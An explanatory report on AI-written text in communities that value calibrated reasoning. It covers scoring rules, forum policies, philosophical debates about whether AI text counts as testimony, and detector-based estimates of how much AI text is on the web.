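# AI-written posts in communities that value calibrated reasoning

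## What these communities are and how AI-written text enters them

Several online communities expect their members to say how sure they are of their claims, show their evidence and correct one another in public. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus do this with probabilities and scores. LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning well, does it mostly by custom. Wikipedia, the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites and some of the stricter boards on Reddit have related habits. People wrote nearly all the prose on these sites until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Since then, language models have written some of the new prose. These are the programs behind such chatbots, and they learn to write from very large collections of text. The same sites supply part of those collections, so an answer that a model wrote for a forum can be used to train a later model.

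### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a forecaster gives a hundred events a 70% chance and about seventy of them happen, she is well calibrated at that level. One forecast isn't enough to judge her calibration, because an event with a true chance of 70% still fails to happen three times in ten. To judge it, readers need many claims by the same person, each with a stated probability and a known outcome.

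The most familiar way to score such claims is the Brier score, which meteorologists first used for weather forecasts. For a yes/no question it is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. Some sites add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes this version, in which the same forecast scores 0.08 or 1.28 and the scale runs from 0 to 2.

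Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and says so, her expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates and says 95%, it rises to about 0.18, and if she plays safe with 60%, it rises to 0.20. A scoring rule is called "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, and not every plausible rule qualifies. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards each forecaster points equal to the probability she put on the outcome that occurred. On the question of whether a fair die will show a six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average under this rule, while a false 5% scores 0.80.

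Good calibration does not guarantee a good Brier score. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. She lacks resolution, the ability to distinguish days when it will rain from days when it won't. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, logged 2,850 staff predictions, of which 743 had come due. The staff were reasonably well calibrated, except for overconfidence at 90% and above, but their overall Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The organisation attributed most of that margin to calibration and saw more room for improvement in resolution.

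### What each site rewards

On Metaculus, users forecast questions about politics, science and technology, and the site scores the forecasts once the answers are known. It uses a logarithmic rule rather than the Brier score. Both are proper scoring rules, but the logarithmic one penalizes confident errors much more. For a yes/no question, the Baseline score compares the forecast with an even guess and equals 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the user gave to the actual outcome. A user who says 80% gets +68 if right and −132 if wrong, while one who says 99% gets +99 or −564. Someone who believes 80% but claims 99% can therefore expect to lose 34 points, instead of gaining 28 by reporting 80%. The Peer score compares each user with everyone else on the same question and sums to zero across them. In tournaments, prize money grows with the square of a user's total Peer score.

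Metaculus also publishes a Community Prediction for each question, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. It does better than most of the users whose forecasts it combines, so a user could earn decent scores by copying it. For that reason, Metaculus hides it for an opening period on many tournament questions. Written comments are secondary to the forecasts. Metaculus' *Community Guidelines* discourage excessive editorialising and refer users to forecasts and track records instead.

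Good Judgment Open, or GJ Open, grew out of a multi-year research project on crowd forecasting. It ranks users by how far their Brier scores beat the crowd's median, multiplied by the share of days on which they had an active forecast. Users can explain their reasoning to one another, but they cannot delete a forecast that has begun to look bad. Manifold is a market where users write their own questions and bet play money on the answers, and the market price serves as the probability. Traders profit by finding a wrong price and moving it, and earn nothing for calibration itself. Manifold's calibration is decent but uneven. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an outside check, found that prices overstated the chance of "yes" by around 8 percentage points early in a market's life, around 6 at its midpoint and about 1 near the end.

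LessWrong strongly expects members to be clear about how confident they are, but it keeps no record of how accurate their ordinary posts turn out to be. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* tells newcomers that members put numbers on their beliefs, writing "a 1% chance or lower" where others would write "extremely unlikely", and that they applaud people who say "oops". Readers can vote on whether a comment is worth having separately from whether they agree with it. *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, an unofficial list of guidelines popular on the site, asks writers to make their rough level of confidence clear and to separate what they observed from what they inferred. Moderators read every newcomer's first submission before it appears. But if a member writes that something has a 1% chance, usually nobody comes back years later to score it, and her standing depends on other readers' votes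 and what they remember of her.

Only the forecasting platforms and LessWrong have explicit calibration norms. This report also covers Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and Reddit because they share part of the practice of calibrated reasoning, and because researchers have measured AI-written text there on a much larger scale. For example, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli collected about 38 million comments from 51 Reddit boards for *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025).

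Wikipedia's verifiability policy places the burden of proof on the editor who adds or restores material. She must cite a reliable publication that directly supports the text, however sure of it she is herself. On Stack Exchange, readers vote answers up or down, and the site displays higher-scoring answers more prominently. Individual sites in the network add their own rules. Skeptics Stack Exchange's *I am a new user here on Skeptics.SE* warns newcomers that answers need references and that readers will check them, whatever the author's expertise.

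Reddit has thousands of separately moderated boards, called subreddits, and two of them matter most here. On r/changemyview, a user posts an opinion and others try to change it. Under the subreddit's rules, as quoted by The Next Web (2019), any user whose view has shifted should reply to the comment responsible with a delta symbol and an explanation. An automated account counts the deltas and keeps a leaderboard. Evidence seems to help persuade users. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* compared the all-time leaders with equally active but less successful users and found that the leaders more often supplied external evidence. r/AskHistorians aims for "serious, academic-level answers", according to its rules as reproduced by History News Network. *MoMoE* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted moderation, lists the rules that moderators enforce there, including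 a ban on speculation and anecdote and a requirement to cite every quotation.

These last rules produce text that a stranger can check, but that text is not necessarily calibrated. If moderators delete speculation, the remaining answers will contain few guesses made with 60% confidence, so a reader cannot learn from them how often such guesses come true.

### Why model developers want this text

A language model learns to continue text the way its training documents do. Most writing on the web makes claims without qualification or is meant to sell something. Writers in calibration-norm communities and their neighbours often state how confident they are, link to the evidence, and concede a point when somebody answers it well. Much of this writing comes with labels that a developer would otherwise have to pay for. A resolved forecasting question pairs a probability with an outcome, a delta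 on r/changemyview marks a comment that changed someone's mind, and votes on Stack Exchange rank competing answers.

Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and Reddit have long been standard sources of training data for language models. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril, Izacard and colleagues, 2023) lists Wikipedia and Stack Exchange among the training sources for Meta's first family of LLaMA models, with the Stack Exchange answers sorted from highest to lowest score. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that includes both Wikipedia and Reddit posts. These descriptions show that developers used the text, but not that a model learns calibration from it, which is harder to establish. The makers of most commercial models publish no comparable list of sources.

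Some people who write for these forums already consider that their posts may be used to train language models. The essayist Gwern has proposed an *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* for LessWrong and similar communities. It would require people to improve AI-written or AI-edited text before posting it, until it is worth both reading and training on. Text openly posted as a sample of AI output would be exempt.

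### Four routes by which AI-written text arrives

People use "AI-generated" to mean several things. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), an interview study of Reddit moderators, found no single definition. Moderators applied the term to images, to text written wholly or partly by a model, and to posts from automated accounts, and some communities banned one of these while allowing another. The account that counts deltas on r/changemyview, which was running years before ChatGPT and makes no arguments, shows why automated posts need to be distinguished from model-written text.

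Texts can differ in who chose the words, who formed the judgement, and whether readers know. Text is AI-written if a language model produced all or most of its wording, whether or not anyone discloses this. Of the four routes below, two bring in AI-written text, and the other two bring in a model's influence without fitting this definition neatly.

A **declared bot** is an automated account labeled as one. In a forecasting tournament, for example, a declared bot might read the news, enter 0.8 on a question about an election and post a paragraph of reasons. LessWrong is more restrictive. Its moderators' 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* lets an AI agent contribute, in nearly all cases, only alongside a person who puts real work into the text and vouches for the result, and the primary author must be an existing human account. People can also declare a single passage instead of a whole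 account. Since March 2026, LessWrong users have been able to put a model's words in a separate block that names the model, a change the moderators announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*.

**The undisclosed paste.** A user copies a question from Stack Exchange into a chatbot and posts the reply under her own name, perhaps without reading it through. The *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* opens by reporting a growing number of posts and comments that looked wholly or partly machine-made, and says an essay pasted straight from a model will not typically meet the site's standards. The text may not reveal that a model wrote it. The reader sees a human account, perhaps one with years of good answers, and an "I think" that doesn't express any person's view.

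In an **AI-edited draft**, a model rewords what a person has written. A moderator of r/AskHistorians interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* imagined an expert on German history who does not speak English very well. Such an expert could draft an answer from her own knowledge and have a model correct the prose. Fluent writers also use models this way. In the discussion under LessWrong's March 2026 announcement, the researcher Neel Nanda said he often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and then edits the result.

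Nanda's case shows that the line is hard to draw. The new policy counted a human draft as "LLM output" if a model had substantially edited it, but not if the edits were light. Nanda thought this covered several of his popular posts, but the moderators said it did not. They allowed transcription with light tidying and suggestions for a few scattered sentences, but not rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs. They worried that a model's rephrasings and added qualifiers change what a text claims, often without the author noticing. In a community that cares about calibration, even a small change can matter, such as "I'd put this at 60%" becoming "this seems quite likely".

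A model can supply the judgement in a post that a person wrote. For example, a forecaster asks a model how likely a central bank is to cut interest rates next month, and it gives 70%. She finds this sensible, enters 0.7 and writes a comment in her own words. LessWrong's 2026 policy counts such text as human-written. Under the policy, facts, arguments and examples that an author found or developed with a model's help do not make a post "LLM output" unless the author also borrows the model's language. Software that inspects wording cannot be expected to detect this kind of help, and a Metaculus forecast may have no wording to inspect, since it can be just a number.

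One person may combine several of these routes. Someone commenting on the 2025 policy said they relied on Claude, Anthropic's model, to turn their thoughts into ordinary language, and estimated that Claude made up around 40–50% of their thinking process. This use involves both editing and borrowed judgement, and the commenter was unsure how the rules applied to it.

### Prevalence, sensitivity and false positives

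Estimating how much of a site's text is AI-written requires a detector, a program that scores each document for signs of machine authorship and flags those that score high enough. Detectors miss some AI-written documents and wrongly flag some human-written ones. Prevalence is the true share of documents in a collection that are AI-written. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written documents that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written documents that it flags.

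Take 1,000 invented posts with a prevalence of 5%, and a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| | AI-written | Human-written | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 5.9% of the posts, which is close to the true 5%, but only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel: it misses ten machine-made posts and accuses nineteen human ones. In general,

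share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

and the second term does not go away when prevalence is low. On a site with no AI-written text at all, the same detector would still flag 20 posts in every 1,000. Even in the example, almost a third of the flagged posts (19 of 59) are the work of people. A false positive rate of 2% sounds small, but it applies to the 950 human posts, while the sensitivity of 80% applies only to the 50 others.

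A detector with a stricter flagging threshold wrongly flags less human writing but misses more machine-written text. La Cava and colleagues set their threshold at 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1 and kept only texts of at least 250 tokens, since detectors do better on longer passages. Their results, which they call conservative estimates of prevalence, are the shares of texts flagged. Estimating prevalence from them would require the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate on Reddit comments.

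The table also requires every post to be classed as either AI-written or human-written. The declared bot and the undisclosed paste are fairly clearly AI-written, and the borrowed judgement counts as human-written because the definition depends on wording. The AI-edited draft is harder to class, and none of the three numbers has a fixed meaning until somebody decides how much AI rewording makes a post AI-written.

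## The main views on whether it matters who wrote a post

Members of these communities disagree about why it matters whether a post is an edited draft or AI-written, and where to draw the line depends on the reason. The authorship view holds that a post is worth reading largely because it expresses a particular person's thinking and that person will answer for it. The quality view holds that all that matters is whether the post is true and useful. The scoring view holds that machines are welcome to contribute under their own names and that people should judge them by their results. Few people hold any of these views without exceptions.

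### The testimony argument

TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, states the authorship view most fully. It argues that when people share words, readers care mainly about the thinking that produced them, and that text from a language model, as of 2025, has no such thinking behind it. TsviBT concludes that model text cannot serve the same purpose as a person's text, so nobody should share it as if someone had written it, and it is unwise to read it that way.

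Where a text came from matters for any claim the reader can't check. The obvious objection to the first premise overlooks this. It holds that readers see only the text, so the text "screens off" the thought behind it: once you have the text, learning where it came from tells you nothing more. But suppose a post says that a certain drug trial will probably fail. That sentence is evidence about the trial if the writer has run such trials, but almost no evidence if the writer predicts failure for every trial. A sentence should multiply a reader's odds by the probability that the writer would write it if it were true, divided by the probability that she would write it if it were false. This ratio can be very different for two people who write the same sentence.

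TsviBT also writes that a person who asserts something vouches that she has good reason to believe it, thinks it relevant, and will keep thinking about it if asked. Readers, in turn, keep track of whom to trust on which subjects, and they make allowance for "this is just a guess". They also trace claims to their source. In one example from the essay, David considers shunning Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, so David has only one source. Readers are in the same position when two posters paste answers from the same model, except that there is no Eve to question. In *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, Srivastava (2025) similarly worries that generating text on a large scale separates words from human thought and erodes accountability.

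TsviBT then argues against posting model text. If the text contains something surprising and you haven't investigated it, you don't know enough to post it. If you have investigated it, you could write something better yourself. If nothing in it is surprising, there is no clear reason to post it. One commenter disagreed that investigating a subject means you could write something better, since knowing a subject and writing readable prose about it are separate skills. TsviBT does accept that the objection applies less the more a person changes the model's text.

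The second premise drew more criticism. A commenter on the essay pointed out that GPT-5 writes code, corrects itself and looks up new information when given a hard enough scientific task, and asked why this was not investigation. TsviBT accepted that models probably have internal states that handle grammar or the fact that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but thought they lacked the deeper processes by which people come up with new concepts. That claim is about models at a particular time, so anyone who bases the authorship view on it has to check it again with each new generation.

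### A version that does not depend on machine minds

LessWrong's moderators drew on TsviBT's essay for their 2026 policy, but their reasoning does not depend on its claim about what models lack. For them, it is enough that the poster did not write the sentence. A commenter on the essay had already argued that even if models turn out to have minds, their text "is not your testimony".

The moderators compared the practice to plagiarism. A plagiarist takes credit from the real author and also misinforms readers about her own beliefs. If the post about the drug trial calls failure "very likely" and a reader asks its author why she is so confident, she might reread the sentence, realise that the phrase came from the model, and admit that she isn't. Until then, every reader would have taken into account a belief that nobody held. One commenter pointed out that the same could happen with a human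 ghostwriter, but said ghostwriters had never been a problem because they cost so much more than a few words from a model.

This premise is much harder to refute than TsviBT's, and it would still hold however much AI improved. It also rules out fewer posts, because a poster who believes and can defend a sentence she didn't write has not misinformed anyone.

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator who partly disagreed with his colleagues' reasoning, was less troubled by false "I" statements than by the loss of what he called "implicit vouching". A writer who posts a sentence vouches that it is interesting and adds something to the conversation, whether or not it gives her own opinion. A model can fill a page with sentences that its user agrees with but would never have thought worth sharing. Another user agreed with Raemon and described writing as a proof of work because the effort it takes, most of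 which models remove, shows that the writer thought the message worth sending.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about philosophy in the post excerpted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers don't have time to check everything, so he thinks they need "evidence about evidence", some sign of whether an argument deserves their attention. Expert authorship is such a sign, and would be even if a model had also produced the same words. He doesn't think that approving a model's draft is a good substitute for writing, because people accept approximate words that they would not have chosen themselves.

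A commenter at Daily Nous wrote that they had always assumed a difficult passage by a human author made sense and was worth the effort of working through. When Claude expanded one of the commenter's own half-written papers and some of the reasoning was hard to follow, they no longer made that assumption.

Other commenters asked how widely Schwitzgebel's point applies. Dale Miller agreed that human authorship helps him decide whether to read an unpublished paper he finds online. But he thought that once *Ethics*, a leading journal, has accepted a paper, the referees' approval is such strong evidence that it is worth reading that authorship hardly matters. Another commenter thought the quality of published papers varies too much for that. Most forum posts, like Miller's unpublished paper, have had no referee, so Schwitzgebel's argument applies better to LessWrong or Reddit than to the journals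 he had in mind. Eli Alshanetsky agreed that an expert's wording has value but rejected a rule requiring it. He argued that without a public way to verify who wrote a text, such a rule would rely on pledges and editors' hunches, and would favour authors the editors already trust.

### The checked proof

Mathematics is the hardest case for the authorship view. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language so that a program can verify every step, and if the program accepts it, the reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. A commenter on TsviBT's essay gave the example of a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. If someone posted a number whose sequence returned to its starting point without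 ever reaching 1, a computer could confirm it, and nobody would care whether a model had found it. Matthew Braham made a similar point at Daily Nous, asking whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, would not be worth reading if an AI had produced it.

Readers can judge a formally checked proof almost entirely from its text, without knowing what thinking produced it. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the English summary, and Raemon's question of whether the result is worth other people's time remains. In the same discussion, Kenny Easwaran said he had heard that AI proofs settle conjectures without producing ideas that other mathematicians can reuse, though he was unsure whether this was accurate or would last. But it is a mistake to reject a checked proof because a machine wrote it, and a flat rule against reading model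 text would require readers to do so.

I take it that authorship matters in proportion to what the reader must take on trust.

TsviBT's essay allows for this, since its argument depends on the observation that most of what people tell one another is fairly or very hard to verify. A checked proof needs almost no trust, but few forum posts are like that.

### The case for judging by quality

One LessWrong commenter who holds the quality view argued that posts are usually about the world, so what matters is how accurate they are, whatever produced them. Another thought that focusing on the thinker instead of the claim makes personal attacks respectable. A third considered most recent models more reliable than most people, "because human reliability is a very low bar to clear". Some philosophers apply this reasoning to journals. They argue that if a journal's main purpose is to spread excellent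 papers, its editors should seriously consider an excellent paper by an AI.

Another argument for the quality view is that AI help lets people post who otherwise would not. One forum user who worked more than 60 hours a week and wrote slowly said the choice was often between developing an idea with a chatbot and never posting it. People who write English poorly have a similar complaint. An essay posted on LessWrong against the 2026 policy raised their case, on the assumption that the moderators had overlooked them. The policy does let members write in their own language and have a model translate word for word, but it does less for members who want a model to improve their clumsy English.

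The same essay's author conceded that models are poor at having ideas, but thought them good at finishing a paragraph whose direction a person has already set. Little is lost, the author argued, if the wording differs slightly from what that person meant, because people chose careless words long before ChatGPT and readers found out what they meant by asking in the comments. The author thought votes could deal with bad posts, but would still have banned posts that nobody had reviewed and all use of models in comments, and would have let readers filter for posts written without AI.

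Seth Herd replied that when people do their own writing, those who write well have often thought well too, so busy readers use polished prose to find good thinking. If models make everyone's prose smooth, readers lose this clue without gaining better ideas. The essay's author came to find this argument more convincing than the others and added a note saying so, but preferred that the site measure effort directly, for example by tracking how long a person spent editing a draft.

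Another difficulty with voting is that somebody has to read a post before voting on it. A model can produce a long post in seconds, but readers may need ten minutes to discover that it has little substance. How well votes sort such posts is an empirical question.

Neel Nanda's objection to the policy is harder to answer because he accepts much of the moderators' reasoning. The policy put many kinds of assistance, involving very different amounts of human work, into a single labelled format that he thought readers would take as a sign to skip the text. He suggested that authors could instead vouch for a post's content as fully as they would for their own writing. He would cut anything a model had added that he considered false testimony. If he does this well, the moderators have no grounds to object based on their own premise.

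One moderator replied that this was roughly the right standard, but that he did not trust people to judge whether they had met it, especially as models become more persuasive. He was willing to let authors ask for a check and an exemption. His disagreement with Nanda is about how often careful authors fail to notice that a model has changed their meaning, which somebody could measure.

### "I was surprised by X"

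Sentences about the writer's own reactions are the hard case for the quality view. The moderators want LessWrong posts to contain sentences such as "I was surprised by X" and "Y felt off to me". These are useful because, for example, when an experienced biologist is surprised by a result, readers learn that it departs from what specialists expected. But if a model came up with the sentence, there was no expectation for the result to contradict. *Chatbot apologies* (2025), a philosophical paper, explains that a chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of first-person language, and that repeating other people's first-person language does not give it first-person beliefs.

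The commenter who imagined the Collatz counterexample compared it with a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. If a model invented the accounts, the collection is worthless, however convincing they sound.

A defender of the quality view can rightly reply that invented reports fail her test because they are false, but readers can't apply that test. Neither readers nor voters can tell from the sentence whether anyone was surprised. In the discussion under TsviBT's essay, for example, a commenter was uneasy about first-person lines in a post that a user called Buck had published with substantial help from Claude Opus. One of the lines was about spending time unsupervised online as a teenager. Buck then posted his original draft, which contained, word for word, both passages the commenter had picked out, so they were honest. Readers could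 establish this only by learning who had written what.

Stated confidence is another such report. "I'd put this at 60%" describes a belief, and if nobody holds that belief, the sentence is false in the same way as a claim of surprise that nobody felt. But once the outcome is known, anyone can score the probability without knowing what the forecaster believed, which isn't possible with a claim of surprise.

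### Labels and scores

The scoring view builds on that advantage. A Brier score is calculated from only a forecast and an outcome, so a tournament can score a declared bot the same way as a person. Readers can check how often the bot's 70% forecasts came true without deciding whether it believes them. If those forecasts are independent and their true rate is 70%, the observed rate after n such forecasts will typically be off by √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). That is about 10 percentage points after 20 forecasts and under 5 after 100. A bot that enters every question can reach 100 sooner than most people.

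A LessWrong user proposed a similar system for prose, in which the site would run AI agents as named authors that earn votes for their own posts. Anyone who submitted text written with a model would list the model as a co-author, and the agent based on that model could then endorse the text or decline to. The user wrote that models have different tendencies, "and personally, I want to find the good ones to ally with".

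Scores alone would not be enough, because readers also need to know how many separate judgements the forecasts represent. If six of ten agreeing forecasters are bots running on the same model, the ten forecasts contain less independent evidence than they seem to. Labelling the bots lets readers discount their forecasts, but it does not help when a forecaster enters a chatbot's answer as her own. A bot's past record also may not apply to its new forecasts if the developer replaces the model but keeps the account.

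The larger limitation is that most writing in these communities is never scored. A tournament can score a bot's forecast of 0.8, but not the reasons given for it, which might cite an article that doesn't exist. On LessWrong, the proposed agents would earn votes, which measure what readers liked.

Labels also depend on honesty, and Nanda's complaint suggests why authors might not be honest. If readers skip labeled posts, authors have a reason to leave the label off. A commenter at Daily Nous cited a study of academic publishing by He and Bu. By his account, it found that only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed AI assistance, which the commenter blamed on prejudice against assisted work. The figure doesn't show how many authors had assistance to disclose, though the commenter was surely right that more than 76 did.

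### Gwern's rule

Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* falls between these positions. It requires people to improve a model's text before posting it. Gwern doesn't want to ban AI, and still hopes it will make people better writers and thinkers.

Gwern thinks improving a text takes real work. The author must check that the references exist and support what the text says, fix any errors, and confirm that a model's edits to her own prose were improvements. He sees this as a matter of fairness, because readers give a comment their time believing that its author tried to make it worth reading. Writing it should therefore never take her much less effort than reading it takes them. Readers have chatbots too, so someone who pastes in a raw answer gives them nothing they couldn't have got themselves. Gwern would treat such comments as spam, with downvotes and bans.

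The rule works well for the checked proof, because verifying a proof and explaining why it matters would count as improvement. It works less well for a statement like "I was surprised by X". An author could check every reference in a draft and still leave in a surprise she never felt, unless she also checks whether each sentence is true of her. She is also the only one who knows how much work she did.

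### Whether a machine can testify

Philosophers have also asked whether a machine can assert or testify at all. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three assumptions that lead standard theories to exclude machines. On these theories, a testifier must intend to tell somebody something, must be someone others can hold responsible as a rational agent, and must be a person one can trust in the full sense. Such a person betrays you if she lets you down, whereas a faulty machine only disappoints you.

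Yet people learn things from machines. When a navigation system announces that a road is closed, the driver believes it. Freiman therefore proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony". A person gains knowledge this way when an AI generates and delivers a true statement with no other human directly involved, and she experiences it much as she would a statement from a person. A comment by a declared bot could qualify, but AI text that someone pastes without disclosing its source fits the definition poorly, because a person chose to post it under her own name.

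Butlin and Viebahn (2025) say in *AI assertion* that an asserter must be open to sanction, a condition closer to the concerns of a forum. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, break this account into three parts: listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, since people track their reliability and developers train them on human ratings. Butlin and Viebahn argue that they fail the third because there is little reason to think that present systems are conscious or care about anything. They compare such chatbots to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report a bad reading. The thermometer responds to complaints, but nobody has punished it. A forecasting bot with a poor score is in much the same situation,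 since its developer may lose prize money but the bot loses nothing that matters to it.

Williams and Bayne doubt that an AI model speaks on somebody's behalf in ordinary chats, because no particular person vouches for the answer. On a forum, the account holder does, and other members can hold her to what she posted. This is close to the moderators' position. But while some spokespeople only read out their employer's words, others have discretion and so make their own claims about what their employer thinks. A model that turns a writer's "60%" into "quite likely" resembles the second kind, and on Butlin and Viebahn's account, nobody can sanction it for misrepresenting the writer.

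Williams and Bayne think the capacity to assert comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is doing something like asserting, though she lacks some of what adults bring to it, and they place chatbots in a similar in-between category, "proto-assertion". Part of their evidence comes from experiments on two LLaMA models, in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. By shifting this activity, they made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. If that is a rudimentary form of belief, TsviBT's second premise is too absolute. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, would concede less, and treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no real difference between a chatbot and a calculator.

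*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the sceptical thesis of its title but allows that readers can still get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from those outputs. They would learn from them as they do from a thermometer, whose readings are useful to anyone who knows how often they are right. This supports tracking how often LLMs are right, but not posting their outputs as one's own opinion.

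### The questions of fact

Part of this disagreement is about what people want from one another when they write, which no measurement will settle. The rest depends on questions that researchers can investigate. If AI-written text is still rare in these communities, readers can go on trusting the name above a post, and strict rules may do more harm than good. If it is common, it matters whether voters pick out the good posts and whether authors notice when a model has changed their meaning, because the quality view relies on both. The scoring view depends on bots that forecast well and whose errors differ enough from other forecasters' to improve the crowd's estimate. The authorship view depends on rules that moderators can enforce without driving away honest writers. Developers who want a clean corpus need a detector or a date cutoff that removes machine-made text without also removing much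 of the human writing they want.

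## How much AI-written text there is

Published estimates of how much text is AI-written range from about 1% of long comments on some Reddit boards to nearly half of new English-language articles on the web. Researchers studied different places and also counted in different ways. Some report the share of documents that a detector flagged, while others correct that share for the detector's mistakes. Some also include text that a model only edited.

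### From flagged posts to prevalence

Researchers who know a detector's sensitivity and false positive rate can work back from the flagged share to prevalence. Rearranging the earlier equation gives

p = (q − FPR) / (sensitivity − FPR)

where p is prevalence, q is the flagged share and FPR is the false positive rate. Subtracting the FPR removes the flags that human writing would have produced by itself, and the division allows for AI-written documents that the detector missed. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, and it works for any imperfect test, including medical ones.

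Suppose a detector catches 70% of AI-written posts and flags 3% of all posts on a forum. If its false positive rate is 1%, the share of posts that are AI-written is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01), or 2.9%. If its false positive rate is 2.5%, that share is only 0.7%. At a false positive rate of 3%, the detector would flag as many posts on a forum with no AI-written text.

| False positive rate | Prevalence with 3% flagged | Prevalence with 30% flagged |
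|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | 42.9% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 42.0% |
| 2.5% | 0.7% | 40.7% |
| 3% | 0% | 40.3% |

When a detector flags a large share of posts, the estimate of how many are AI-written depends mostly on the detector's sensitivity, and the false positive rate hardly matters. If 30% of posts are flagged and the false positive rate is 1%, a sensitivity of 90% implies that 33% of posts are AI-written, while a sensitivity of 50% implies 59%. On a forum with little AI-written text, the estimate depends mostly on the false positive rate.

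Both of these rates depend on the kind of text, so researchers can't simply look them up. A detector that rarely flags human-written news articles may flag many human-written product pages.

### The web as a whole

The most thorough estimate is that about 24% of pages on the public web contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022 (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

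They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month and supplies much of the text used to train language models. The pages came from 71 snapshots, the first from January 2019. To include enough pages from prominent sites, they sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, which measures how many other domains link to a domain and how important those domains are. They took every domain in the top tier and a random sample from each of the others, then weighted the results to match the whole archive. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

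The researchers scored all the pages with Open Pangram, a free model trained on examples of human and AI writing. They also scored pages containing English with Binoculars, which needs no such training and rates a text by how predictable it is to two language models.

The researchers measured false positive rates on snapshots from before 2022. Almost no AI-written text was online then, so they treated nearly every flag on those pages as a mistake. They had set Open Pangram's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old bilingual ones. With a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72%, the correction formula would have wrongly put the prevalence of AI-written text on those English pages at about 5%. False positives also clustered on particular domains, perhaps because the detector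 was reacting to page templates instead of prose.

The researchers also ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This is good evidence that Open Pangram's flags were false alarms rather than early machine text.

Sensitivity was harder to measure, since nobody has a list of which recent web pages are AI-written. The researchers instead used labelled test collections, in which Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the English AI text, depending on the collection. In other languages it caught only 36%. They excluded test texts that resembled Open Pangram's training data, because including them would have overstated its sensitivity and lowered the prevalence estimate by roughly a fifth.

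The researchers then combined all this in a Bayesian model, which started with plausible ranges for prevalence and both error rates and narrowed them to the values that best fit the data. Each combination of language, length, tier and domain type had its own prevalence, and the error rates could shift once after 2021. The model gave a 95% probability that prevalence in August 2026 was between 22.9% and 24.4% (the 95% credible interval).

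The prevalence of AI-written text was 11.6% in the top tier of about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, Wikimedia and Harvard. It was 27.5% in the lowest tier, which holds nine-tenths of all domains and includes many small businesses and personal sites. The two lowest tiers together accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth since December 2021. Prevalence was 32.8% on English-only pages and 17.0% on pages with no English. Differences in page length, language and domain type explained little of the gap between tiers.

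The prevalence of AI-written text was 30.2% among pages of 300 words or more, twice that among pages under 150 words. This comparison is weaker than the others because the model used the same detector sensitivity for all lengths. Detectors tend to miss more AI-written text when it is short, which may explain some of the difference.

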